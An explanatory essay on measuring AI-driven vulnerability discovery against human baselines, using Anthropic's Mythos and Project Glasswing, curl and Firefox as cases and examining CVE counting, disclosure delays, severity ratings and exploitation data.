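# Judging AI vulnerability discovery against the rate at which people already find bugs

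## What a discovery baseline is and how vulnerabilities come to be counted

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone break a security property, for example by reading data they should not see or running their own code on another person's machine. People have searched for such flaws for decades by reading code and running automatic tools on it, and since 2024 they have also used AI systems. A discovery baseline is the rate at which people found vulnerabilities in a given piece of software before an AI system was used, or would have found them without it.

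The baseline matters because most claims about these systems take the form "the model found N vulnerabilities in project X". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, passed on one of them from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser: Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had identified. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about.) Schneier called the number extraordinary, and it may well be. But a reader needs to know several things before calling any N large:

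- how many vulnerabilities people usually find in X;
- over what period the N finds accumulated;
- how much searching went into them, in hours, machines or money;
- how many of them somebody else would have found anyway.

It also helps to know what the N items are, since the unit is less firm than it looks.

### What counts as one vulnerability

A bug is any mistake that makes a program misbehave. Only some bugs are vulnerabilities, and the people who maintain the code often have to decide which. In May 2026, for example, the developers of curl, a widely installed tool and library for transferring data over networks, received a Mythos analysis of their code that listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to *curl up 2026 summary*, by curl's founder Stenberg (2026), the project's security team spent some hours on the list and accepted one as a vulnerability. Three were false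 positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the team judged the other to be "just a bug".

The five items were candidate findings, meaning suspected vulnerabilities that nobody had yet checked. The one that survived was a confirmed find, meaning that the maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer had accepted it as real. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems have achieved in vulnerability research, makes the same distinction.

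Public counts of vulnerabilities are based mostly on CVE records. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international programme that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a standard identifier and an entry in a shared list. The programme authorises organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, to assign the identifiers. Many of these organisations are software companies or open-source projects, and the maker of a product usually gets to decide first whether a flaw in it receives an identifier.

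The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out how issuers should count vulnerabilities. Issuers should assign two identifiers to two flaws that developers could fix independently, but only one if they are unsure whether the flaws are independent. A flaw in shared code gets a single identifier, however many products contain that code. Issuers may later merge, split or reject records.

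That leaves much to judgement. Stenberg (2026) explains in *a CVE dispute* that curl grades its security problems from LOW to CRITICAL but issues no identifier for a few it considers lower than LOW, where the steps to harm are so convoluted that in practice no user is likely to encounter them. Under the programme's rules, however, an issuer who is unsure should err on the side of assigning an identifier. Two projects with identical code could therefore publish different vulnerability totals. Comparing a project with its own past is safer, provided it still assigns identifiers in the same way.

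Severity scores also involve judgement. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 9.0 or above is Critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds scores to CVE records, warns in its *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". When a vendor withholds details, NVD staff assume the worst case, so a record with no details scores 10.0.

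### When a find becomes public

People who find a flaw seldom publish it the same day. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the maintainer privately and allow a fixed time for a fix before publishing details, commonly 90 days according to Lbath and colleagues. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. If they do, the team waits another 30 days after the patch before publishing details. For example, under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, details of a flaw patched on day 47 come out on day 77. Without a patch, details normally come out on day 90. For flaws that attackers are already using, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

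A flaw that a team finds in April may not be visible to outsiders until July or August, so a public count taken in May could miss it. Project Zero has tried to narrow this gap. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would publish the vendor, product and filing date within about a week of each report, but no technical details. The trial also covered Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities. If a finder doesn't publish such a list, outsiders cannot count its reports as they are filed.

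### One flaw from 2001 to 2026

CVE-2026-8932, a flaw in curl, shows that a single vulnerability can have many dates. The curl library keeps network connections open so that it can reuse them. Some programs prove their identity over such a connection with a certificate and a private key. If a program changed certain of its identity settings, especially those for the private key, the library could still reuse a connection made under the old settings.

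| Step | Date | Public source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw enters the code | March 2001, in curl 7.7 | curl's own announcements |
| Someone discovers it | Unknown; no later than 13 May 2026 | None |
| Finder reports it to curl | 13 May 2026 | curl's advisory |
| Issuer reserves the identifier | 19 May 2026 | CVE record |
| Fix and advisory come out | 24 June 2026, in curl 8.21.0 | curl's advisory |
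| CVE record appears | 3 July 2026 | CVE record and NVD |

The report and fix dates come from curl's *CVE-2026-8932* (2026), the reservation date from OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-8932* (2026), and the publication date from both OpenCVE and NVD's *CVE-2026-8932 Detail* (2026). The flaw was more than twenty-five years old, the oldest vulnerability yet reported in curl, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*.

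A monthly chart built from NVD's publication dates puts this flaw in July, while one built from curl's advisories puts it in June, which is a different quarter and a different half of the year. Neither chart shows when anyone found it. The CVE Program warns that the reservation date does not necessarily show when someone discovered a flaw or told the vendor, either. NVD says it leaves reserved identifiers out of its data, so its dataset did not include this one from 19 May to 3 July.

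Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, still uses the reservation date. He takes the gap between a record's reservation and its publication as a lower bound on the time from discovery to disclosure. That bound depends on the record being published at the same time as the advisory. For CVE-2026-8932 the gap is 45 days, but the record was published nine days after the advisory, which came only 42 days after the report. The measure can therefore be too high for a single flaw, although it may still be serviceable across thousands of records. The larger limit, as Mosk says explicitly, is that he observes disclosed vulnerabilities, whose number reflects discovery, checking and the decision to publish together.

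The sources also rate the flaw's severity differently. Curl rated it Low, but the score on its CVE record is 7.5, which is High. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-8932* (2026) lists the 7.5 but gives the flaw low priority because curl rated it Low. A tally of "high-severity finds" could include it or leave it out with equal justification.

The advisory also doesn't show what part AI played. It credits Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research but names no tool, although Aisle makes one of the AI tools that had already scanned curl. Lbath and colleagues found that few CVE records name the tool behind a finding, so any count of AI finds from those records is a lower bound.

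### Two baselines and a ratio

The historical baseline is the rate of confirmed finds in the same code before anyone used the AI system on it, which an analyst can look up. The counterfactual baseline is what the rate would have been during the AI search if nobody had used the system. An analyst has to estimate this, for instance from firms that lacked access to the model, as Mosk does.

Dividing the rate of finds with the AI system by either baseline gives a rate ratio:

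rate ratio = (finds per month with the AI system) ÷ (baseline finds per month)

In an invented example, people confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in a project over two years, or one a month. An AI system then joined the search, and 12 more were confirmed over the next three months, or four a month. That is four times the historical baseline. But if other researchers were also improving and would have found two a month during those three months without the AI system, the new rate is twice the counterfactual baseline.

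The choice of base year can matter just as much. Stenberg reported in May 2026 that curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. These reports are candidate findings from many sources, so the figures do not measure any one tool.

The numerator can also overstate how many finds the AI system added. Suppose the system made 11 of the 12 finds in the example and outside researchers made one. The announcement would credit the system with 11. Without the system there would have been six finds, so it added six, and its other five replaced finds that people would have made. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. Mosk found that after a group of large US firms got early access to Mythos, outside researchers reported about half as many vulnerabilities in those firms' code and more in other firms' code. This complicates the estimate because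 the researchers who moved lowered the count in the first group's code and raised it in the code that an analyst might use for comparison.

A baseline without the AI system being judged also rarely excludes other AI tools now. Mosk describes his estimates as the effect of access to Mythos relative to the AI tools that other firms already had. A report that takes its baseline from the years before such tools existed measures a different and probably larger effect.

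### Effort times yield

Even a sound ratio does not explain why finds rose. For that it helps to split the expected number into two parts:

expected finds = effort × yield per unit of effort

Effort can be measured in researcher-days, computing time or money. Yield is the number of confirmed finds per unit of effort. It depends on the method and on the latent stock, which is the vulnerabilities in the code that nobody has yet reported. In the simplest model, the latent stock holds *S* flaws and each day of searching has the same small chance *d* of finding any particular one, so the yield is *d* × *S* per day.

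In the invented numbers below, expected finds triple for three unrelated reasons.

| Scenario | Effort (days) | Chance per flaw per day (*d*) | Latent stock (*S*) | Yield per day | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| More effort | 300 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Better method | 100 | 0.0003 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Buggier code | 100 | 0.0001 | 3,000 | 0.3 | 30 |

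Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these rows apart, and only one of them is evidence that the new method is better. A log of effort would identify the "more effort" row. To separate the other two, the developers could keep using the old method on the same code for a while. If it still yields 0.1 finds a day, the stock of bugs has not grown and the new method explains the increase. If it now yields 0.3, the code has become buggier. Lbath and colleagues advise finders to publish the number of targets and reports behind each result, which would supply part of the missing effort column.

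Multiplication gives a good estimate only while the flaws found are a small share of the stock. Each fixed flaw leaves one fewer to find, so over a long search the expected number found is closer to *S*(1 − e^(−*dE*)), where *E* is the effort. Real flaws also differ in difficulty, and the easy ones tend to be found first, so the number found per unit of effort can fall faster than the stock does.

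Curl's experience fits that. Before the Mythos scan, its developers had already used several AI tools, mainly from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI, which had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. The Mythos report described about 20 bugs. Stenberg reasonably concluded that the earlier tools had "many more and easier bugs to find". They had the benefit of a first sweep, meaning the first time a new search method is applied to a body of code. If Mythos had gone first, the totals might have been reversed, so they are a poor way to rank the tools.

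### Three questions, three baselines

People cite counts like these to answer quite different questions. One is whether the system can find real flaws at all, which needs hardly any baseline. A single confirmed flaw that nobody had reported before is enough to show that it can, and the share of candidates that are confirmed when checked indicates how far to trust the rest. Mythos passed this test on curl, where one of its five candidates was confirmed.

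Judging whether an AI system finds vulnerabilities at a higher rate than people would requires a counterfactual baseline, which is an estimate of what people would have found in the same code with the same effort or cost. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) asserted that no human team could have found that many so fast. That is plausible, but the total alone cannot establish it without such a baseline.

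A high rate of discovery is not evidence that a system finds flaws people would *not* find. Testing that means checking which of the system's finds people also made, or would have made in time. Mozilla said it had seen no bugs in Firefox that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher", but people may never find a bug that they could have found. For example, curl's advisory notes that CVE-2026-8932 resembles a flaw with an identifier from 2022, before AI systems were reporting vulnerabilities in real software. People were evidently able to find that kind of mistake, yet this one went unfound for twenty-five years.

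## From candidate findings to confirmed vulnerabilities: audits of what AI reports contain

A historical baseline based on CVE records counts only flaws that someone reported and an issuer published. Companies announcing AI results often count every suspected flaw in their model's output. Dividing the number of suspected flaws by the number of published records gives a large but meaningless ratio.

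Anthropic's work on open-source software shows how much the choice of stage matters, because the company publishes a count for almost every step between a suspected vulnerability and a fix. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own code. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an Anthropic update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The update breaks down only the open-source results by stage.

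| Stage, open-source scan, May 2026 | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 100% |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 26.9% |
| Of those, assessed by reviewers | 1,752 | 7.6% |
| Judged valid (90.6% of those assessed) | 1,587 | 6.9% |
| Confirmed as high or critical (62.4% of those assessed) | 1,094 | 4.8% |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 | 2.3% |
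| High or critical, patched | 75 | 0.3% |
| High or critical, with a public advisory | 65 | 0.3% |

The count falls from 23,019 to 65, fewer than three in a thousand. Rejections account for very little of that fall. Reviewers rejected 165 of the 1,752 candidates they assessed and judged another 493 less severe than the model had. Nobody had yet assessed the other 4,450 that the model rated high or critical. The later rows also include unchecked findings, since up to 175 of the 530 reported flaws went to maintainers on the model's rating alone.

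Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates and projected nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. This assumes that the unassessed candidates would be confirmed at the same rate as the assessed ones. If they were confirmed only half as often, the total would be about 2,500.

The evidence for the 23,019 figure is even weaker. By that date outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates of all severities, so they had seen only about 150 of the roughly 16,800 that the model rated medium or low. Multiplying 23,019 by 90% would therefore not give a count of confirmed vulnerabilities.

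### The count in November

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the same programme, last updated on 2 November. The May column below comes from a copy of the version Anthropic (2026) released with the Glasswing update. Coopersmith (2026) quoted that version's main totals on a security mailing list at the time, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Stage, all severities | 22 May | 2 November | Share of November candidates |
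|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 1,900 | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Judged valid by the firm | 1,726 | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 | 4.9% |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | 8.5% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 1.7% |
| CVE identifiers assigned | not given separately | 230 | 0.6% |

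Only the last row resembles a historical CVE count. Using the 37,966 candidates instead would inflate a rate ratio by a factor of 165. Even the 230 is slightly too high, because it includes identifiers that issuers have assigned but not yet published. The dashboard listed 95 public CVE records in November, covering 91 findings because four findings have two records each.

The programme had also produced 503 GitHub Security Advisories, notices that projects publish through the code-hosting site GitHub. Adding these to the 230 would count many flaws twice, because many have both. An advisory can also cover several flaws. One for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, for example, covers three of Anthropic's findings. If an analyst's baseline is a project's past advisories, the right numerator is that project's new advisories.

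The dashboard does not show how many reports maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied. The number of patches is the closest measure, although some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and those fixes would be missing from a CVE baseline too.

### Who chose the sample and who judged it

Six outside firms engaged by Anthropic reproduced each issue before deciding whether it was real, and in November they judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. That rate is high, but the reviewed findings are not a random sample of the list, because Anthropic gives priority to findings it considers severe. The rate also excludes the reports that went directly to maintainers without this check, about 63% of those they received, in some cases because they had asked for unreviewed findings.

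A finding that a firm calls "valid" may also be already known, or be one that the maintainer doesn't want to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the true-positive rate includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to address, for instance because the project considers them outside the attacks it defends against. Maintainers can be much stricter than a firm. Of the published reports that curl received from Anthropic's scanning service, it accepted fewer than half as vulnerabilities.

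Duplicates matter because a CVE count is meant to include each flaw once. Anthropic found that many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another, and after it stopped counting them, three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, put the number marked as duplicates at roughly 1,654 in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report then had 7,349 entries, so more than a fifth were repeats. If unreviewed candidates repeat each other as often, the 37,966 figure considerably overstates the number of distinct flaws.

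VulnCheck thought it suspicious that the true-positive rate rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals piled up. The definition mostly explains this, since a duplicate of a real bug still counts as a true positive. The rate measures how often the model describes a real defect, but a baseline needs the number of distinct, previously unknown defects. Garrity (2026) gives more telling evidence on that number in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a VulnCheck analysis from September, which found that 18 findings in the ledger had a patch before Anthropic reported them.

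Many audits also include reports without a verdict. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) studied maintainers' verdicts on bug reports in open-source projects. Reports of bugs that AI had discovered had a valid rate 10.92 percentage points lower than other reports, but 62.37% of them had no definite verdict. Among reports that maintainers had decided, those with any AI involvement were valid about as often as the rest. Counting undecided reports as failures therefore gives a much lower valid rate than leaving them out. Giving both figures is more honest, since the true rate could lie anywhere between them.

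More AI reviewers will not necessarily settle the undecided cases. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that did not exist. A single practical test disproved it. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) had models recheck findings by reading the source code without running anything, which rules out that kind of test. A report should state whether its reviewers reproduced each flaw or only read the code.

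### Severity depends on the judge

Anthropic's claims are often about high- and critical-severity flaws, and the share that deserves those labels varies with who assigns them. In May, reviewers confirmed 62.4% of the assessed findings that the model had rated high or critical. The November dashboard compares the model's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, and the firms placed 96% of the model's high or critical findings in those two bands. The two percentages are not comparable, because the November comparison covers only findings in the ledger, meaning those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. It leaves out most of the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed, presumably including the false positives.

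Even in this favourable sample, the "critical" label was unreliable. The model rated 302 findings critical, and the firms agreed on 170 of them.

Maintainers agreed with the model's severity ratings less than the firms did. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both the model and the maintainer, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and that the model does not have when it rates a flaw. This is plausible, and it is a reason to prefer the maintainers' ratings when comparing the findings with their earlier advisories. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) examined 4,281 reports from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report, and also found that language models misjudge severity.

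Vulnerabilities that people found earlier usually have a CVSS score from the issuer or from NVD. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, pointed out that the ledger gives ratings in words without the underlying CVSS metrics, so the model, the firms and the maintainers may each have used a different scale. Comparing Anthropic's "high" with NVD's "High" is therefore unreliable. A better test would have one group of raters score a mixture of vulnerabilities found by AI and older ones found by people in the same projects, with the finder's name removed.

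### Does low exploitation mean that AI discovery is overhyped?

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) judged AI-discovered vulnerabilities by whether attackers had exploited them. He combined CVE records that credit Anthropic with a list of AI-assisted discoveries from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, for a total of 1,061 vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%). Only 126 of Glasswing's findings had become published CVE records, and attackers had exploited one, in the publishing platform Ghost. Garrity concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and that its impact was "real but modest".

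He considered the 1.3% to be in line with the 1.4% rate for all vulnerabilities, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the half-year (495), divided by the number of CVE records published in the same period. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year.

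A fairer comparison is between the AI finds and other records of the same age. The 1.4% implies about 35,000 records published in the half-year, and roughly 200 of those (0.6%) had evidence of exploitation within 31 days. Including every flaw on the list whose evidence came within a year of publication raises the rate to at most 1.0%. On this comparison, attackers used the AI-attributed flaws slightly more often than other new ones, but 14 cases are too few to distinguish 1.3% from 1.0%.

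A larger problem is that exploitation depends on what attackers choose to attack. A third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Many of Anthropic's public records concern different software, such as the cryptography library wolfSSL, FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. A serious flaw in a library may attract no attacks because it is laborious to exploit, or because the developers fixed it in time, which is the purpose of looking for flaws. Exploitation is some evidence of a flaw's importance but poor evidence of how many flaws an AI system can find.

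The study also came early. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) noted that Glasswing had started only in April, and the comparable Microsoft and OpenAI programmes in May. For exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, so a record published in June had barely had time to appear there. Flaws still under embargo could not be in the data. Garrity acknowledged that evidence of exploitation often arrives late.

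He also cited the ledger, which had not grown since its launch in May with 1,611 entries. That argument has since expired, as the ledger had 7,349 entries by November. VulnCheck had by then traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, up from 126, and attackers had used two. (The 442 exceeds the dashboard's 230, probably because VulnCheck also counts records from outside the open-source programme.)

So the narrower conclusion, that Anthropic's finds had not led to a wave of attacks, held up into November. That conclusion does not justify "overhyped" if the claim at issue is about discovery. VulnCheck's better argument against the headline numbers is that the 442 records are roughly 0.5% of all CVE records published in 2026. That compares published records with published records, though it too leaves out everything still in the queue.

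### Allowing for the lag

Anthropic argued in May that disclosed vulnerabilities are a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do. It gave three reasons why so few had patches: most reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure window, some maintainers fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded.

The November figures allow a rough test of the first reason, the disclosure window. By then, all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were more than 160 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, only 39% of the reports would have a fix. The maximum is somewhat higher because Anthropic later removed some reports as duplicates. Still, the disclosure window can no longer explain most of the missing patches for those reports.

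Overloaded maintainers are a better explanation for the low fix rates, and there are precedents. Lbath and colleagues calculated that maintainers had fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that firms had reviewed and 5% of those Anthropic sent directly. Between 2019 and 2023, before AI systems were reporting flaws in real software, kernel maintainers fixed 26% of reports from syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel, within 90 days. But 94% of the 87 reports from Google's Big Sleep had a fix. The programmes differ in their targets and in the severity of what they report, so the method of reporting may not fully explain the difference in fix rates. Still, a low fix rate is evidently normal for reports sent in bulk, and it does not show that the flaws were not real.

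Public records of Anthropic's finds therefore mainly measure how fast people can check, report and fix them. Between 22 May and 2 November, the candidate list grew by about 91 findings a day and the number reported grew by about 21 a day, after the removal of duplicates. A model that found twice as many candidates would have lengthened the queue but might have barely changed the number of CVE records.

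The simplest way for a capability report to allow for this is to follow every group of reports for the same length of time. Instead of a running total, it would give the share of AI reports that had a fix or a CVE record 90 days after submission, and the same share for earlier human reports to the same projects. It would leave out reports submitted less than 90 days ago. Average patch times can have a similar problem. Anthropic wrote in May that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only patches that had already landed, it leaves out the slow ones.

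When recent months matter, an analyst can estimate how many records are still to come:

estimated total = records published so far ÷ share normally published by that age

In this invented example, an analyst counts on 1 November.

| Month of report | Records published so far | Share normally published by that age | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| July | 35 | 70% | 50 |
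| September | 10 | 20% | 50 |

Discovery appears to have collapsed in the raw counts but is flat in the corrected ones. The corrected estimate is fragile for recent months. If the usual share for September were 10%, for example, its total would be 100. The shares have to come from past delays, and Lbath and colleagues provide one source of these. They sampled advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' finds to vendors, and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians cover only flaws that vendors fixed, so they don't account for the many reports in a bulk programme that never get a fix.

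Finders can also let outsiders count findings that are still under embargo. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company withheld the details and just said "trust us". Anthropic partly addresses this with a ledger that lists a hash for each finding. The hash is a short string computed from the finding's full description, and it reveals nothing about what the description says. When the embargo ends, Anthropic publishes the description, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text has not changed.

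This proves that the description existed when the hash appeared, but not that the flaw is real. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash went online. Garrity found in September that the company had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. The ledger and the dashboard also differ on fixes. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 ledger findings marked as fixed, 15 more than in September, while the dashboard's number of patches had risen by 208 to 629. The ledger omits some details until a flaw's disclosure window closes, which may explain part of the gap.

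Past disclosure delays will soon be a worse guide to when Anthropic's findings become public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the change takes effect in 2027. If it applies to flaws reported from 1 January, details of a severe, unpatched flaw reported on 20 December 2026 would become public on 20 March 2027, while details of one reported on 20 January 2027 would become public on 19 February. Flaws from both periods would become public in the same few weeks, so the monthly count of disclosed flaws would jump even if the model found no more than before.

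## Public vulnerability records as a time series

Changes in publishing practice affect the whole CVE list, not only Anthropic's finds. The list counts published records, and that count has shifted several times for reasons unrelated to how well anyone was searching. These shifts can distort estimates of how many records would have appeared without AI, because analysts make those estimates by extending the past trend of the list, which is the main public series on vulnerabilities.

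### Breaks in the series

*CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (Sinterhauf, Aßmuth and Kaltefleiter, 2026) examined 245,456 CVE records from 2009 to 2024. In 2016 the CVE Program let many more organisations issue identifiers, and the yearly number of records rose steeply afterwards, with a jump in 2017. The rule change can explain this rise without a sudden improvement in searching, because flaws that would once have gone unnumbered received an identifier.

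The average delay between reserving an identifier and publishing the record also fell, from more than 400 days in 2013 to about 33 in 2024. A shrinking delay temporarily raises the number of records published, because older records with long delays come out alongside newer ones with short delays.

Another break came in February 2024, when the Linux kernel's developers became an issuer. They assign an identifier to almost any fix that could affect security, because the kernel runs on so many kinds of device that they cannot tell which bugs matter where. Many fixes that would earlier have been treated as ordinary bug fixes therefore became CVE records. Bulk issuers such as Patchstack, a company that collects flaws in WordPress plugins, had a similar effect. BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* reported that forecasters had named Linux and Patchstack as new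 contributors influencing the volume of records.

Existing issuers can also change what they do. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, compared the first four months of 2025 and 2026:

| Issuer | Jan–Apr 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Gamblin's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | Larger team, and identifiers for old advisories |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | Identifiers for flaws no other issuer had claimed |
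| Linux kernel | 804 | 1,022 | Steady growth |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | More frequent disclosure |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | Partly AI discovery with Anthropic |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | Fewer disclosures in WordPress plugins |

GitHub's increase is by far the largest, but some of it is backfill. GitHub was adding CVE identifiers to many advisories it had already published without them. Those records have 2026 publication dates, although people found and disclosed the flaws earlier. Patchstack's fall of 1,391 records doesn't show how the overall rate of discovery changed either, and it hid part of the growth elsewhere.

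Over shorter periods, the counts depend on issuers' work schedules. Issuers published 42.8% of the records in those four months of 2026 on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, and only 8.1% at weekends. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on one Tuesday a month. On 25 March 2026, 619 records appeared, including 248 from Patchstack, 116 from the Linux kernel and 87 from Apple. The spike in daily counts on that date reflects when issuers published the records rather than when people found the flaws.

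### What grew in 2026

Lbath and colleagues give the most detailed account of the past two years, based on the CVE list as of 31 October 2026. Issuers published 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, 2.3 times as many. Within 2026 the monthly count nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

Two thirds of the increase came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. This concentration is a reason to suspect changes in publishing practice, especially at GitHub and VulnCheck. But the other issuers still added about 16,700 records, which is growth of at least 42% even if we assume the six published nothing in 2025. Lbath and colleagues also found increases in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest issuers. Gamblin's explanation, that GitHub and VulnCheck were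 expanding the catalogue, accounts well for January to April but not for the whole year.

Growth also differed by type of issuer. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as a year earlier, whereas between 2019 and 2025 their yearly growth had never exceeded a factor of 1.3. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew by a factor of only 1.6, although they had been growing faster than the vendors' since 2022. If these two groups account for all records, vendors and projects published about 55% of the records in 2025 and contributed nearly 80% of the increase.

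Lbath and colleagues suggest that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far, reasoning that vendors always had access to their own code, so something else must have changed. That is plausible, but a vendor decides both how hard to search and which of its own finds to publish. If a company began issuing identifiers for flaws found by its staff, after years of fixing them silently, the same pattern would appear. Records are also classified by issuer rather than individually. GitHub sells software but mostly issues identifiers for other people's open-source projects, so if it counts as a vendor, the 2.8 includes its backfill.

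### Holding the issuers fixed

An average over all records can shift when the mix of issuers changes, even if no issuer's records have changed. In an invented example, a software vendor's flaws are mostly severe and a bulk issuer's are mostly not.

| | Records in 2025 | Records in 2026 | Severe share, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 500 | 600 | 60% |
| Bulk issuer | 500 | 2,400 | 20% |
| All records | 1,000 | 3,000 | 40% in 2025, 28% in 2026 |

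Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that finders were turning up less serious flaws. To remove the effect, an analyst keeps each issuer's weight from 2025 and applies it to the 2026 shares:

adjusted share = sum over issuers of (share of 2025 records × severe share in 2026)

Here that gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, so nothing has changed.

Lbath and colleagues made this correction for the share of records rated Critical or High. Without it, the share rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% for July to October 2026. With the issuers of 2025 held fixed, the share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% for July to October 2026. New or growing issuers therefore do not explain the rise, but it began well before 2026.

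Reweighting works for shares and averages but not for totals, because an issuer's volume is part of what a total measures. For totals, the analyst can keep only the issuers that were active in both periods. That would remove the kernel's arrival from a comparison of 2023 with 2024, but not GitHub's backfill from a comparison of 2025 with 2026, since GitHub was an issuer in both years. To account for the backfill, the analyst has to either drop records of flaws that were already public under another name or report the result with and without GitHub.

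### Why the published totals differ

Other groups have produced quite different numbers for the same year. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a data page from the AI research group Epoch AI, tracks CVE records by the organisation that reported them. Its headline comparisons include only high- and critical-severity flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses a count of vulnerability disclosures. Greig (2026) reported its monthly totals in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*.

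| Series | What it counts | Earlier month in 2026 | Later month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | All published CVE records | 4,302 (January) | 16,949 (October) |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Vulnerability disclosures | 5,045 (January) | 10,740 (August) |
| Epoch AI | High and critical records, 21 organisations | about 1,550 (June) | about 2,500 (July) |

Google's January figure is 17% higher than Lbath and colleagues'. Gamblin, who also counted CVE records by publication date, got 4,283 for January, so the gap probably comes from a difference in definitions. A series of disclosures can include flaws without a CVE record, and it can date a flaw to the vendor's announcement, which may come weeks before the record. Even counts of the same CVE records differ a little. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for 2026 by the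 afternoon of 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning.

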